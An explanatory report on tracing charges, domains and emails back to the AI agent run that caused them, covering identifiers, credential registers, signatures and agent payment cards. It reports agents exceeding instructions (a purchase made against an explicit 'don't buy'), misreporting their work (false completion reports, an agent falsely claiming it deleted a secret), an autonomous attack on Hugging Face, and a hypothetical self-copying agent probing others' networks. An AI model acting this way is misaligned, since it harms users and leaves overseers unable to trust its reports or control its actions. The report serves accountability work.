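# Tracing payments, domains and messages back to the AI agent run that caused them

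## What is an agent's trajectory, and what records does it leave with other companies?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act over many steps, for example by searching the web, filling in forms, paying by card and sending email. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent deals directly with the outside world. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this difference with a flight-booking website. An agent's actions leave records outside its own software. A bank records the charge, a registrar (a company that sells internet domain names) records the domain, and a mail provider records the message. Tracing an action means starting from one of these records and finding the specific agent activity that caused it.

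Tracing is difficult because the evidence is split among several companies. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task.

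### Agents, runs and trajectories

The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and keeps its logs. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from start to end. The trajectory is the ordered record of a run. It contains the instructions, the model's reasoning if the operator keeps it, and the tool calls with their results and times. A step is one entry in the trajectory, usually a single tool call with its result. For example, a shopkeeping agent might search for available domain names in one step and order one from a registrar in the next, which would also include the registrar's reply.

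Publications use different terms. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "trial" for one attempt at a task and uses "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" interchangeably. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses "owner" for the human who configures and controls an agent, which is close to "operator" in this report, and "provider" for the company that supplies the model.

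A run is easy to identify when someone hands over a task and the software stops at the end of it, but some agents run continuously. Those that Shapira and colleagues studied ran around the clock. By default, a timer woke them every 30 minutes to check for anything that needed attention, and scheduled jobs could run in separate sessions. The operator of such an agent has to choose whether to divide its activity into runs by task or by session, and has to log each boundary as it happens.

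### What a purchase, a domain and an email leave behind

A third-party record is an entry that another company keeps about an agent's action. Purchases, domain registrations and emails produce these records, but on quite different timetables.

A card purchase normally produces two entries, an authorisation and a final charge. When the agent submits the card number, the shop's payment processor asks the bank that issued the card to approve the amount, and the bank answers within seconds. The authorisation includes the amount and currency, the time, the shop's name, a four-digit code for its line of business, an approval code and some form of the card number. The final charge follows when the shop claims its money, usually one to three working days later. The amount may differ from the authorisation if the shop sends only part of the order or the exchange rate moves, and a different version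 of the shop's name may appear on the statement. Refunds arrive as separate entries, sometimes weeks later, and card-network rules commonly allow about 120 days for a dispute. The bank, the card network, the processor and the shop each hold part of this information. Often only the shop has the list of goods, the customer account and the delivery or email address.

A domain registration leaves one record with the registrar and another with the registry, the organisation that runs an ending such as .com. The registrar keeps the customer account, the payment, the contact details the buyer entered and often the network address the order came from. The registry keeps the domain name, the registrar's name, the times of creation, last update and expiry, and the name servers, which direct visitors to the machine that hosts the site. Anyone can look up the registry's record for most common endings,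 though registrars usually hide the holder's name and address.

A domain's registry entry appears within seconds of a successful order, and its creation time stays fixed for as long as the registration lasts. The holder can change much of the rest, including the host the name points to, the contact details and the registrar, so a domain may sit empty for weeks before going live. If automatic renewal is on, the registrar will also charge the card again a year later.

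An email leaves copies and log entries with the sender's and recipient's mail providers. The message carries the two addresses, a subject, a date, a message identifier and a line from each server that handled it, timestamped by that server's clock. Delivery normally takes seconds, but if the receiving server is down, the sending server keeps trying, often for several days, and a failure notice may follow. The delivered message doesn't change, but the recipient can delete it, and providers eventually discard their delivery logs. A complaint about the message creates another record with its own date and can come at any time afterward.

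Records of a run can keep appearing after it ends, so an operator who checks only the runs active on the date in a bank statement will often check the wrong ones.

### Why the trajectory is not enough

How much an operator needs other companies' records depends on what it has logged itself. An operator with good logs may need little from those companies, because the trajectory already contains the order to the registrar and the text of the email.

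Often the only record available is the agent's closing report, and such reports are poor evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents against the agents' own records, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). In a separate set of 339 such claims, which the agents had conceded after a user objected, 69.3% overstated the task's success. These figures are for coding agents, and shopping agents may do better or worse.

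*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested a situation closer to that of an agent that depends on other companies. The experimenters withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Across nine deployments, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was just as incomplete as before. An agent waiting for the result of an order it has passed to a checkout service is arguably in a similar position.

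Reports also leave things out. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) found that only 52.0% of the tested facts about the state of a task could be recovered from the accumulated reports, while the agents could supply 93.6% of them when asked. This is a good reason to keep the full trajectory. Investigators who rely on asking the agent have to know what to ask, and they won't ask about a domain that nobody has noticed.

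Trajectories also have gaps. OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for the logs that software produces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* make it optional to record the model's input messages. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also allow logging software to filter or shorten the output messages, and carry a warning that these are likely to contain personal data. An operator can therefore follow the standard and have a record of times, model names and token counts, but not the text of the email that somebody is complaining about. Similarly, Yang and colleagues could not settle 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because the records did not establish the state of the work at the relevant moment.

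Even a complete trajectory contains only what the tools returned. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome for this reason. An agent's final message may be that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

Shapira and colleagues observed a case where an agent's report contradicted the mail provider's record. A researcher who did not own the agent, named Ash, emailed it a fictional password and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so after some back and forth it wiped its local email setup instead and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. Because the local reset had happened, the log would have shown a successful command, and the provider's copy was needed to show that the command had not done what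 Ash reported.

Third-party records are useful here because some of their fields come from other companies' systems rather than from the agent. These include the bank's approval code, the registry's creation time and the receiving server's timestamp. The agent itself typed the contact name on the domain, the subject line of the email and the delivery address on the order, and these can be as wrong as anything else it writes. When a trajectory and an outside record conflict, it makes sense to check who supplied the fields in question before deciding which to trust.

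### An invented example: 40 runs and three records

Suppose a firm runs 40 copies of one shopkeeping agent at the same time, each looking after a different small online shop. All of them have the same model, the same tools and nearly the same instructions. The firm then learns that a registrar has charged it $11.28, that a domain nobody at the firm recognises has gone live, and that a stranger has complained about an email. It needs to find out which run caused each of these.

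The charge may have paid for the domain or for a different one, and the email may be unrelated to both. One run could have caused all three records, or three runs could have caused one each. An employee with the company card could also have made the charge without any agent. Even if we knew that agents caused all three records, a random guess among the 40 runs would have a one in 40 chance of being right for a single record. Independent guesses for all three would have a one in 64,000 chance of all being right.

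Much of the confusion about tracing comes from answers that are correct but incomplete. The firm could have a correct answer at any of the following levels and still not have the answer at the next level down.

| Level | A correct answer in the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company whose model wrote the email | Which of its customers was using the model |
| Operator | The firm | Which person or system at the firm |
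| User | The employee who set the task | Which of the agents that this employee uses |
| Agent | The shopkeeping agent | Which of its 40 copies |
| Run | One of the 40 executions | Which action within it |
| Step | A single order sent to the registrar | Whether the instructions allowed it |

According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), an outsider with a complaint about an agent can see what it did but not the model provider, session or account behind it. The provider has logs that it can tie to an account, but it cannot see the agent's actions in the outside world or pick out the session responsible among the many running at the time.

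Chocron and colleagues cite the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. The companies traced the attack to its source only when they connected their investigations. The protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose leads to the responsible session and account at the provider. That may be enough for a stranger receiving an agent's emails, because it identifies somebody who can stop them. It is less useful to the firm running the agent, which already knows that the account is its own.

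Even the top level, the model provider, can be recorded incorrectly. The OpenTelemetry conventions have a field for the provider but note that its value may differ from the actual provider, because several hosting platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models. The conventions also have separate fields for the agent and the conversation. In the example, all 40 copies could have the same agent name and version, and quite possibly the same agent identifier. Only the conversation field, which identifies a single session or thread, would be likely to distinguish them.

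Delegation can hide which agent started a task. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B, and B uses an outside add-on that calls another company's service. The log correctly shows that B made the call, but it doesn't show that A started the task, so anyone who wants to know why the call happened has to look for A.

The bottom row of the table returns to the example of Luitel's shirt. Investigators can find the right transaction by matching the user, the provider and the specific agent, and still have no proof that the user authorised it. The retailer may have accepted a permission that the user granted weeks earlier, while the instruction not to buy stayed in the agent provider's systems. Attribution identifies what caused the charge. Whether the agent had permission is a separate question, but it is hard to answer without first finding the run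 and its instructions.

### Why the run, and not the agent

It can be hard to identify the agent responsible for an action because it is unclear what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030, in which a user accepts a Claude agent's offer to speed up the home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7 and sends out cheap Qwen agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist. One routing decision came from something that identified itself as a particular build of Claude, and nobody will claim it. Even the original Claude agent and its copies could count as one actor or as eighteen.

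Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks that the word "identity" runs together. Thin identity ties each act of an AI to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity divides AI systems into distinct, lasting agents, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law could direct penalties at the right one. They find thick identity much the harder and give six reasons:

- An agent can work as a swarm of copies.
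- Models from different companies can act together.
- The parts of an agent can change one by one until nothing of the original is left.
- Instances can appear and vanish within minutes.
- Copies can branch from a common past, with no clear original.
- Outsiders have to infer goals from behaviour, since nobody can read them off the model's internals.

Their remedy is a new kind of legal entity, owned by humans and run by AIs, which would have to put a digital certificate on everything it did.

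The firm with the $11.28 charge needs to find the one run that sent the order, so that it can read the instructions and steps that led up to it. Thin identity links all 40 runs to the firm and doesn't distinguish between them. Thick identity might well count the 40 copies as a single agent, if their goals are similar enough, which would also leave the charge unexplained.

This makes the run the more useful unit for tracing. The operator's software starts each run and can number it then, without anyone having to define what an agent is. If the operator kept the log, a four-minute run is as easy to look up a year later as one that lasted a week. If a run branches, each branch can get its own number.

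Chan and colleagues use a related concept, the agent instance, which is a model together with its history, tools and memory for a particular user. They compare it to the process number that an operating system gives each running program. A run is narrower, since one instance can carry out many tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers at roughly the instance level, not just for types of agent or model, so that investigators can tell the actions of identical copies apart.

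The choice does not resolve every difficulty that *How to Count AIs* lists. Swarms are still awkward, because an operator can log a helper agent either as part of the run that created it or as a separate run. If the operator gives the helper its own number and a reference to the parent run, the record can be read either way.

### Joins and the two ways they go wrong

A join links a third party's record to the run that caused it and, if possible, to the step. The easiest joins use a value that appears in both the third party's record and the run's, such as an order number, or the operator's list of which card or mailbox was assigned to each run. Without either, the operator has to compare times, amounts and wording, and the match is only probable.

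A false match is a record joined to a run that did not cause it. For example, the firm makes a false match if it attributes the $11.28 to run 31 when run 12 bought the domain, or to any run when an employee paid. A missed match is a record joined to no run even though a known run caused it. The firm cannot measure missed matches by counting its unexplained records, because some of those records may not have been caused by any run.

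After a missed match, the charge stays on the list of open questions, where somebody may come back to it. If the firm makes a false match, it takes the charge off the list and corrects or shuts down run 31, while run 12, which made the charge, keeps buying domains.

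## How can the same identifier appear in the agent's log and in another company's record?

A shared identifier is a value that appears in both the trajectory and the third-party record. This can happen in two ways. The agent's software can attach a reference to its request, and the other company can store that reference with the order. Or the operator can give each run its own card, key or email address, which the other company will normally record anyway. An operator that does this keeps a credential register, a table showing which run had each credential and the start and end times of its use.

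The firm with 40 shopkeeping agents could have explained the $11.28 charge in a minute if run 12 had sent its run number with the domain order and the registrar had printed it on the invoice. The card number in the bank's record would also have identified the run if run 12 had paid with a card that no other run held.

### What a good identifier needs

Luitel used years of data-breach records to follow organisations over time. When an organisation's identifiers changed or failed to match, its history split into several incomplete ones. The record of an agent's purchases can split in the same way, and the table shows how this could happen with the domain order from run 12.

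| Property of the identifier | A failure in the example | Effect on the join |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to the run | All 40 copies send the reference "shopkeeper" | The firm finds the agent but not the run |
| Carried to the other company | Run 12 logs a reference, but its browser submits the order form without it | Missed match |
| Stored there | The registrar's web server receives the reference and discards it | Missed match |
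| Hard to forge | Someone else puts run 12's reference on an order | False match |
| Retrievable later | The registrar deletes the reference after a day, and the firm asks a month later | Missed match |

Forged references do the most damage because they give the firm a wrong answer that looks certain. Accidental duplicates can do the same. For example, if the operator restarts run 12 from a saved copy and the software keeps the old reference, two executions will share it. The firm also can't use a reference on an invoice to trace the run once the operator has deleted the log it points to.

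### References that travel with the request

Engineers already have a standard way to follow one operation through many services. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the body that sets web standards, defines a header called `traceparent`. A header is a line of information that software sends along with a web request. One of W3C's examples has this value:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

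The hyphens separate four fields, all written in hexadecimal digits (0–9 and a–f):

- **Version** (`00`) gives the version of the format.
- **Trace-id** (32 digits) identifies the whole operation and normally stays the same from one service to the next.
- **Parent-id** (16 digits) identifies the individual request. Each service that takes part in the tracing puts in a new value before it calls the next service.
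- **Trace-flags** (`01`) holds on/off settings. Version 00 uses only one, "sampled", which means that the caller may have recorded data about the request.

A companion header, `tracestate`, has room for up to 32 entries in which tracing products can put identifiers of their own.

An operator could start one trace per run and log a new parent-id for each tool call. A registrar that stored the header would then have a trace-id that identifies the run and a parent-id that identifies the tool call. Two runs are very unlikely to share a random trace-id, which has 128 bits. The chance of any duplicate among *n* runs is roughly *n*²/2¹²⁹, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ for a billion runs. Some older systems have only 64-bit identifiers and fill the remaining digits with zeros, which raises the chance to about 3% for the same number of runs.

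Tracing can fail at the receiving company, which has little reason to keep the header. W3C notes that setting the sampled flag does not guarantee that anyone will record the trace. A service may restart the trace with a new trace-id for privacy reasons, though W3C suggests limiting this to cases such as authentication requests to or from outside services. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists broken traces as a common problem, because systems along the way lose the context or restart the trace. The charter also leaves browsers' built-in handling of these headers out of scope, so an agent that orders through an ordinary web page will probably send no `traceparent` unless its operator adds one.

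Trace identifiers are also easy to forge, since anyone can put one in a header. W3C warns that an attacker could create enough false duplicates to make monitoring data unusable. The next version of the standard, Level 2, adds a flag for random trace-ids, which helps prevent accidental duplicates but not deliberate ones.

Payment companies have a better reason to store a caller's reference, at least for a while. If the connection drops after an agent requests a refund, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through. An idempotency key is a value the caller sends so that the company can recognise a second attempt and return the first result instead of paying twice. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes keys of up to 255 characters and an error if a caller reuses one with different details. Each key belongs to a single request, so an operator that logs it can match the payment to a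 step as well as a run.

These keys don't last long. Under version 1 of its API, Stripe may remove a key once it is 24 hours old. Lead Bank keeps keys valid for 48 hours, and Plane may expire them after 30 days. Elements' *Idempotent Requests* sets a limit of 72 hours and says the keys are not meant as a permanent archive. A company may keep the key longer in other logs, but an operator facing a card dispute after 120 days can't count on that. Two different requests can also end up with the same key, because Stripe treats a request that reuses a removed key as new.

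Free-form metadata fields are more durable because they are part of the payment record itself. According to Stripe's *Metadata*, an account holder can attach up to 50 entries to charges, refunds, transfers and other objects, with names of up to 40 characters and values of up to 500. Stripe's *Metadata use cases* suggests storing identifiers from the account holder's other systems, and a run number would fit this well. If an agent refunds a customer, the firm's software can write the run number on the refund, so that an employee who opens the refund months later can go straight to the run.

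Nobody checks the run number, however. Stripe doesn't use metadata to approve or decline a charge. Square, another payment company, only stores and returns the entries, and doesn't show one application's entries to other applications. It makes sense for the operator's software, rather than the model, to fill in the field, because a model could copy the wrong run number without causing an error.

In an ordinary purchase, the buyer's agent has no access to the idempotency key or metadata, because the shop is the payment company's customer and sets both. The firm can use them for refunds from its own account. For the domain order, a shared identifier would depend on the registrar offering a field for the customer's reference.

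An access token, the data that software presents to get into a protected service, can also carry a reference. Many tokens contain claims, which are statements signed by the system that issued the token. One claim usually names the user. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegating access, also has a claim for the party acting on the user's behalf, and a token can have its own serial number. The agent can't alter a signed claim without invalidating the token, so the claim is better evidence than metadata. But the service has to copy the claim into its log, and a claim that names only the user and the agent will be identical for all 40 copies, so the firm would need a separate token for each run.

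### Credentials issued to one run

Giving each run its own token can work even if the service ignores the token's claims, because many services log which credential a caller used. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* describes log entries with fields for a token's identifier and hash. The hash is a fixed-length value computed from the token, and nobody can practically recover the token from it. The operator can store the same hash in its credential register and compare it with the one in GitHub's log, so neither log has to contain the token.

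The same method works for cards and mailboxes. A bank needs the card number to process a charge, and a mail provider needs the address to deliver a message. Virtual cards (card numbers with no physical card) and scoped API keys (which let software use a service within set limits) make it practical to issue a credential at the start of a run and cancel it at the end.

The register must record times as well as names if a credential is ever reassigned from one run to another. Suppose run 12 holds a card from 09:00 to 09:40 on Monday, and run 31 gets the same card on Thursday. Run 12 orders the domain at 09:12 on Monday, but the final charge appears on the statement with Thursday's date. An employee who looks up the card by that date will attribute the charge to run 31, while one who uses the authorisation time will correctly identify run 12. It is simpler never to reuse a card. The operator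 still has to keep the row after cancelling the card, because refunds and disputes arrive later.

A register records which run received a credential, but a different run may have used it. If run 12 saves its card number in a shared notes file and run 31 pays with it, the register will match the payment to the wrong run. Run 12's log provides a check, because it should contain an order at about the time of the payment if run 12 made it. The software that starts a run should also write the register entry before it hands over the credential. Then a crash between the two steps leaves, at worst, an entry for an unused card rather than a working card that nobody can trace.

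The methods differ most in how much they ask of the other company:

| Identifier | What the other company has to do | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | Accept the header and store its values | Run and step | The company has little reason to store it |
| Idempotency key | Support such keys and retain them | Step | It may expire within days |
| Metadata field | Offer the field and return its contents | Run or step | Nobody checks the value |
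| Token claim | Read the claim and copy it into a log | Run, if each run has its own token | It often names only the user or agent |
| Credential for one run | Log which credential the caller used | Run | Another run may use it |

Giving each run its own credentials is the obvious place to start for an operator dealing with banks, registrars and shops that don't track its runs. A reference sent with each request is still worth adding where the company will store it, because when a run places five orders with one card, the card number alone can't show which charge belongs to which order.

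### What a signature adds

A plain-text reference is easy to copy. safnet (2025), a personal blog, demonstrates this with Copilot, the coding agent of the code-hosting company GitHub. The blogger let Copilot work on a project, then copied the author details from its commit (a saved set of changes to the code) onto a commit of their own. GitHub displayed the blogger's commit as Copilot's work. The fake lacked the green "Verified" badge that GitHub gives to signed commits, but this was little help in telling it from a real one, because the blogger had found no way to make Copilot sign its commits either.

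Since April 2026, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has signed every commit it makes, according to *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (GitHub, 2026). A badge on each commit shows that the agent made it and that nobody has altered it since. The agent can also work on projects that accept only signed commits, which it couldn't do before.

Software signs a message by combining it with a secret key to produce a value that anyone can check with the matching public key. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. An operator that signs a request containing a run reference gives the other company evidence that the operator's system sent that reference with that request.

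If the 40 copies share one signing key, the signature shows that the firm's system sent the order, but identifying the run as 12 rather than 31 still depends on trusting whoever filled in the reference. Someone who steals the key can produce valid signatures, and someone who captures a signed request can resend it unless it contains a time or a one-time number that the recipient checks. A valid signature on an order is also no evidence that the user wanted the goods.

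Signing schemes for shopping agents may not identify the individual run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes early efforts by Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare to help merchants distinguish agents acting for real consumers from unverified or malicious bots. A merchant can make that distinction without knowing which of a firm's 40 runs is making the purchase.

### GitHub's link from a commit to its session

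GitHub's commercial cloud coding agent links every commit it makes to the logs of the session that produced it. Since March 2026, each commit message has included a line called `Agent-Logs-Url`, which GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes as a "permanent link" to the full logs. The commit names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Reviewers can see Copilot's "internal monologue" and the tools it used in the logs.

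The design does well on most of the properties in the first table. The link leads to one session and is stored in the commit message, so it lasts as long as the commit does. Because the agent signs the commit message, changing the link would break the signature. However, a developer can drop the link when combining several commits into one, and it works only while GitHub keeps the logs and the reader has permission to open them.

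GitHub also records sessions on its servers, including actions that produce no commit. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes a log of agents' actions, such as opening a request to merge code. The log has one field for the person who initiated the action and another, `agent_session_id`, for the session. Enterprise owners can view the last 180 days.

Since July 2026, enterprises have also been able to stream their own copy of the sessions. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feed of prompts, responses and tool calls. GitHub's documentation lists the fields of each streamed record, including the user, the time and a request identifier, but no separate field for the session. It also says that GitHub shortens the contents of records that would exceed 1 MB. An enterprise may therefore have to match the streamed text to the audit log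 itself.

GitHub could link commits to session logs without asking anyone else because it runs the agent, keeps the logs and hosts the commits. The shopkeeping firm has a harder problem because it can't make a registrar or a bank add a similar link.

### AGTP, a proposal for signed identifiers between companies

*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes a set of identifiers that would work between companies. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft is one person's proposal and has no formal standing at the IETF. Its second revision was published on 1 June 2026, with an expiry date of 3 December. The identifiers are part of a larger design in *Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP)* (Hood, 2026), which proposes a dedicated protocol for agent traffic that now travels over the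 ordinary web.

The draft arranges its identifiers in four layers:

- **Persistent:** an Agent-ID for the agent and an Owner-ID for the person or organisation accountable for it.
- **Context:** a Session-ID and a Task-ID, which group related requests.
- **Interaction:** a Request-ID, a Response-ID and an Action-ID.
- **Governance:** an Evaluation-ID for the policy check before an action, and a Decision-ID for its verdict, such as "permit" or "deny".

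Suppose run 12 orders its domain from a registrar that supports the protocol. It creates a Request-ID, logs it and sends it with the order. The registrar's system adds a Response-ID and an Action-ID, then signs a record containing all the identifiers. The Request-ID is now in both the firm's log and the registrar's signed record, so the firm can use it to join the two. Hood requires the caller to create this identifier because a caller could not use one assigned by the server to prove that it had issued the request before the server received it. The draft's closest equivalent to a run number, the Task-ID, is optional, so the firm's own log still has to connect each Request-ID to a run.

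A further identifier, the Audit-ID, protects the sequence of records. It is a hash of the whole signed record, and each new record includes the Audit-ID of the one before:

Audit-IDₙ = SHA-256(signed recordₙ), where recordₙ contains Audit-IDₙ₋₁

Each record contains the hash of the previous one, computed with SHA-256, a standard hash function. The first record has 64 zeros instead. If someone alters the third record, its hash changes and no longer matches the value in the fourth. The registrar holds its own signing key, so it could still rewrite the third record and rebuild every later one. A customer who had kept a copy of an original record could expose this.

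Hood acknowledges that the chain gives no protection against someone who has stolen the signing key. The draft also allows unsigned records during development, which verifiers must treat as unverified. Its rule for gaps seems too strict, because it treats any missing link as evidence of forgery or omission, even though an ordinary software crash could cause one. Hood has not yet defined how different companies' systems would reconcile their chains, which an investigation across companies would need most.

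The biggest obstacle is adoption, because the Request-ID is useful only if the registrar also supports the protocol. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews other proposals for agent identities and for identifiers of single instances. It describes these proposals as being at an early stage and says it is too soon to judge whether they would be effective or practical at scale.

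### "This run did it" and "this run was allowed to do it"

A shared identifier would lead investigators to the run in which the agent bought Luitel's shirt against instructions, but it would not settle the dispute over the purchase. The retailer may have accepted the order because the agent had a valid access token from an earlier permission, and the identifier would not have given the retailer any reason to refuse.

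Luitel sets out five conditions for settling such a dispute:

1. **A verifiable link between the user's account, the agent at that time and the task.** The agent provider puts all three into a signed authorisation record.
2. **Limits specific to the task.** For the shirt, these might be to search for 15 minutes, buy nothing and pass no purchasing power to another agent. The user approves them before the agent starts.
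3. **A verifiable link across the transaction.** A random task reference travels with every request, and each participating company stores it.
4. **A check before each action.** At checkout, the retailer compares the purchase with the signed limits and blocks it, even though the token would have allowed it.
5. **Records that reveal later changes.** The retailer records the agent, the task reference, the rule it applied, the time, its decision and the outcome.

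The user would then get a plain-language receipt showing that the agent had tried to buy the shirt and the retailer had blocked the purchase.

The task reference serves as a shared identifier, but Luitel states that it confers no authority. Permission depends on the limits and the check at checkout. GitHub's commit link similarly takes a reviewer to the session that changed the code, but the reviewer has to read the instructions to judge whether the change was within the task. AGTP's Decision-ID also records that a policy system permitted an action, although the policy may have been broader than what the user asked for.

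Confusing the two questions can also produce a false match. Suppose the firm authorised run 31 to buy a domain and told run 12 only to look for available names. An investigator who sees the $11.28 charge may attribute it to run 31 because that run had permission. But if the charge was on run 12's card and run 12's log contains the order, run 12 bought the domain without authorisation.

Luitel wants task references to be short-lived, because even a random number can link a person's activity across services. Short-lived references can still be used in late disputes if companies stop accepting them for new requests when the task ends but keep the entries that already contain them. Google's AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, meets some of the five conditions but doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence.

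Even with all five in place, the limits may not match what the user meant. The provider has to turn an ordinary sentence into rules that a retailer's software can apply, and the user may approve the result without reading it closely. If "find me a shirt for less than $30" became permission to spend $30, a purchase at that price would pass the retailer's check. Luitel therefore proposes that the provider keep the original request so that investigators can compare it with the rule.

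## How is a payment traced to one run?

The simplest way to trace a card payment is to give each run its own card. The card normally stays the same from the first request for approval to a refund months later, so the operator can look it up in the credential register at any stage. Newer payment protocols produce signed evidence of what the user approved. This evidence mostly identifies the user, the agent's provider or the purchase, so the operator still needs its own log to find the run.

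### A card payment from tool call to renewal

Suppose run 12 submits a registrar's order form at 09:12 on Monday. The payment passes through several stages, each with its own record. In the clearing stage, the registrar claims its money and the final charge appears.

| Stage | Typical time | Fields that could carry the join | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 09:12 on Monday | Issuer's identifier for the card, shop, price, order number | The run may crash before it logs the order number |
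| Authorisation | Seconds later | Card, authorisation number, time, amount, shop | Some authorisations never lead to a charge |
| Clearing | One to three days later | Card, link to the authorisation, final amount | The amount and the shop's name may change |
| Refund | Days or months later | Card, shop, amount | It may have no link to the original purchase |
| Renewal | A month or a year later | Saved card, customer account at the shop | No run made a tool call that day |

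The authorisation is the best record for finding the step, because it happens within seconds of the tool call. It can also contain a reference that the buyer chose, since the buyer can control the metadata on its card. In an ordinary purchase, the shop controls the metadata on its own payment record.

Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards that a business can create for its agents. When someone tries to pay with one, Stripe sends the business the amount, the shop's name, category, city and country, and any metadata the business attached to the card. The example metadata in the documentation contains an agent identifier and a customer's order number, and a business could equally well include a run number. Stripe returns the metadata with the final charge, usually within one or two days.

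The trajectory should include the issuer's identifier for the card rather than the card number, because a log full of card numbers is worth stealing. The last four digits don't reliably identify a card. Among 40 cards with random endings, there is about a 7.5% chance that at least two share an ending. A firm that created 40 new cards a day would be certain to have duplicates within nine months, because there are only 10,000 possible endings.

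### Cards for an agent, a run or a purchase

A business can create a virtual card in seconds, limit the card's spending and the types of merchant that can charge it, and cancel it without affecting other cards. The limits also help with tracing, since a card that works only at domain registrars can't have paid for anything else.

One card for each agent suits purchases that continue for months, but in the example all 40 copies would share it. A card for each run identifies the run that made the payment. A card for each purchase also identifies the step, but the run needs a new card for every order.

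Ramp, which provides business cards and expense software, offers cards for single purchases. According to Ramp's *Agent Cards*, the agent requests a new card number when it is ready to buy. The card works at one merchant, up to the requested amount, and expires after its first authorisation or after 12 hours. Because the agent creates the card with a tool call, the trajectory normally includes that step just before the order. The operator needs the step to identify the run, because Ramp's audit log attributes the purchase to the agent acting for a user, and any of that user's runs could have made it.

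An agent can't buy everything with these cards. Ramp does not yet support charges to a saved card, which rules out subscriptions and usage-based bills. It also doesn't support 3-D Secure, an identity check for online payments in Europe, the UK, India, Japan and some other places. Ramp blocks some shop categories too, including computer network and information services, a category that some web hosts use.

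With Stripe, a business can give each agent its own long-lived card with a monthly limit, or create a single-use card for one task or session.

Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a consumer version in Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The agent requests a one-time card and explains the purchase, and the user must approve each request before Link releases the card. An investigator could later see what the user approved, but the explanation comes from the agent and may be wrong.

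### Who may create a card

An agent that can create cards can create one without adding it to the firm's register. Stripe lets a business give an agent this ability through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. A safer approach is for ordinary software to create the card and record the run number in the card's metadata and the register.

Mercury, which provides business accounts and cards, has stricter rules, but its documentation is inconsistent about them. Mercury's *Agent cards* page describes a type of virtual card whose number an agent can retrieve by itself. The page says in one place that an agent "can never create new cards", and in another that agents can't create agent cards through Mercury's software interfaces, "only non-agent cards".

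Mercury's technical documentation supports the narrower rule. *Create a card* describes how software can request an ordinary virtual card, with an optional label that could hold a run number. Mason's *Vault API* explains that the interface rejects such requests for agent cards. An agent with enough access to a Mercury account could therefore create an ordinary card on its own.

The agent would have trouble spending with an ordinary card because, according to Mason, software can retrieve full numbers only for agent cards. Mercury's *Issue and manage cards via API* confirms that a request for an ordinary card's details doesn't return its full number. But a person could copy the number from Mercury's app for the agent, and an agent controlling a logged-in browser might be able to read it there. Mercury's *Cards* says that every card must belong to an existing user, so the charges would appear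 under an employee's name, which could easily lead to a false match. The firm can look for such cards by regularly comparing Mercury's list of cards with its own register.

The rule also makes it tedious to give each run its own Mercury card, because a person has to create every agent card in the app. A firm could instead create 40 agent cards once, lend each to one run at a time, and record the times in the register. Mercury keeps some records of the requests that reveal card numbers, which might help confirm when a run obtained its card.

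| Card | Who creates it | When it stops working | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe single-use card | The business's software, or an agent with permission | After use | The purchase |
| Ramp agent card | The agent, within a budget the user can access | After one authorisation or 12 hours | The purchase |
| Mercury agent card | A person | When a person freezes or cancels it | The agent, or the run if only one run holds it at a time |
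| Link one-time card | Link, after the user approves | After use | The purchase |

### Adding the run to the register at approval

Some issuers let the business itself approve or decline each payment as it happens. This is a good moment to record the run, because the payment has just started and the firm can still stop it. With Stripe, the process could work like this:

1. Run 12 logs that it is about to pay the registrar, then submits the order.
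2. Stripe sends the firm's server an authorisation request with the card's metadata.
3. The server finds that run 12 holds the card and checks that it has an unfinished order with this shop for about this amount.
4. The server writes the authorisation number, run, step and time into the register.
5. The server approves the payment.

The run has to log the order before submitting it. Some agent software writes a log entry only when a tool returns its result, and by then the approval is over.

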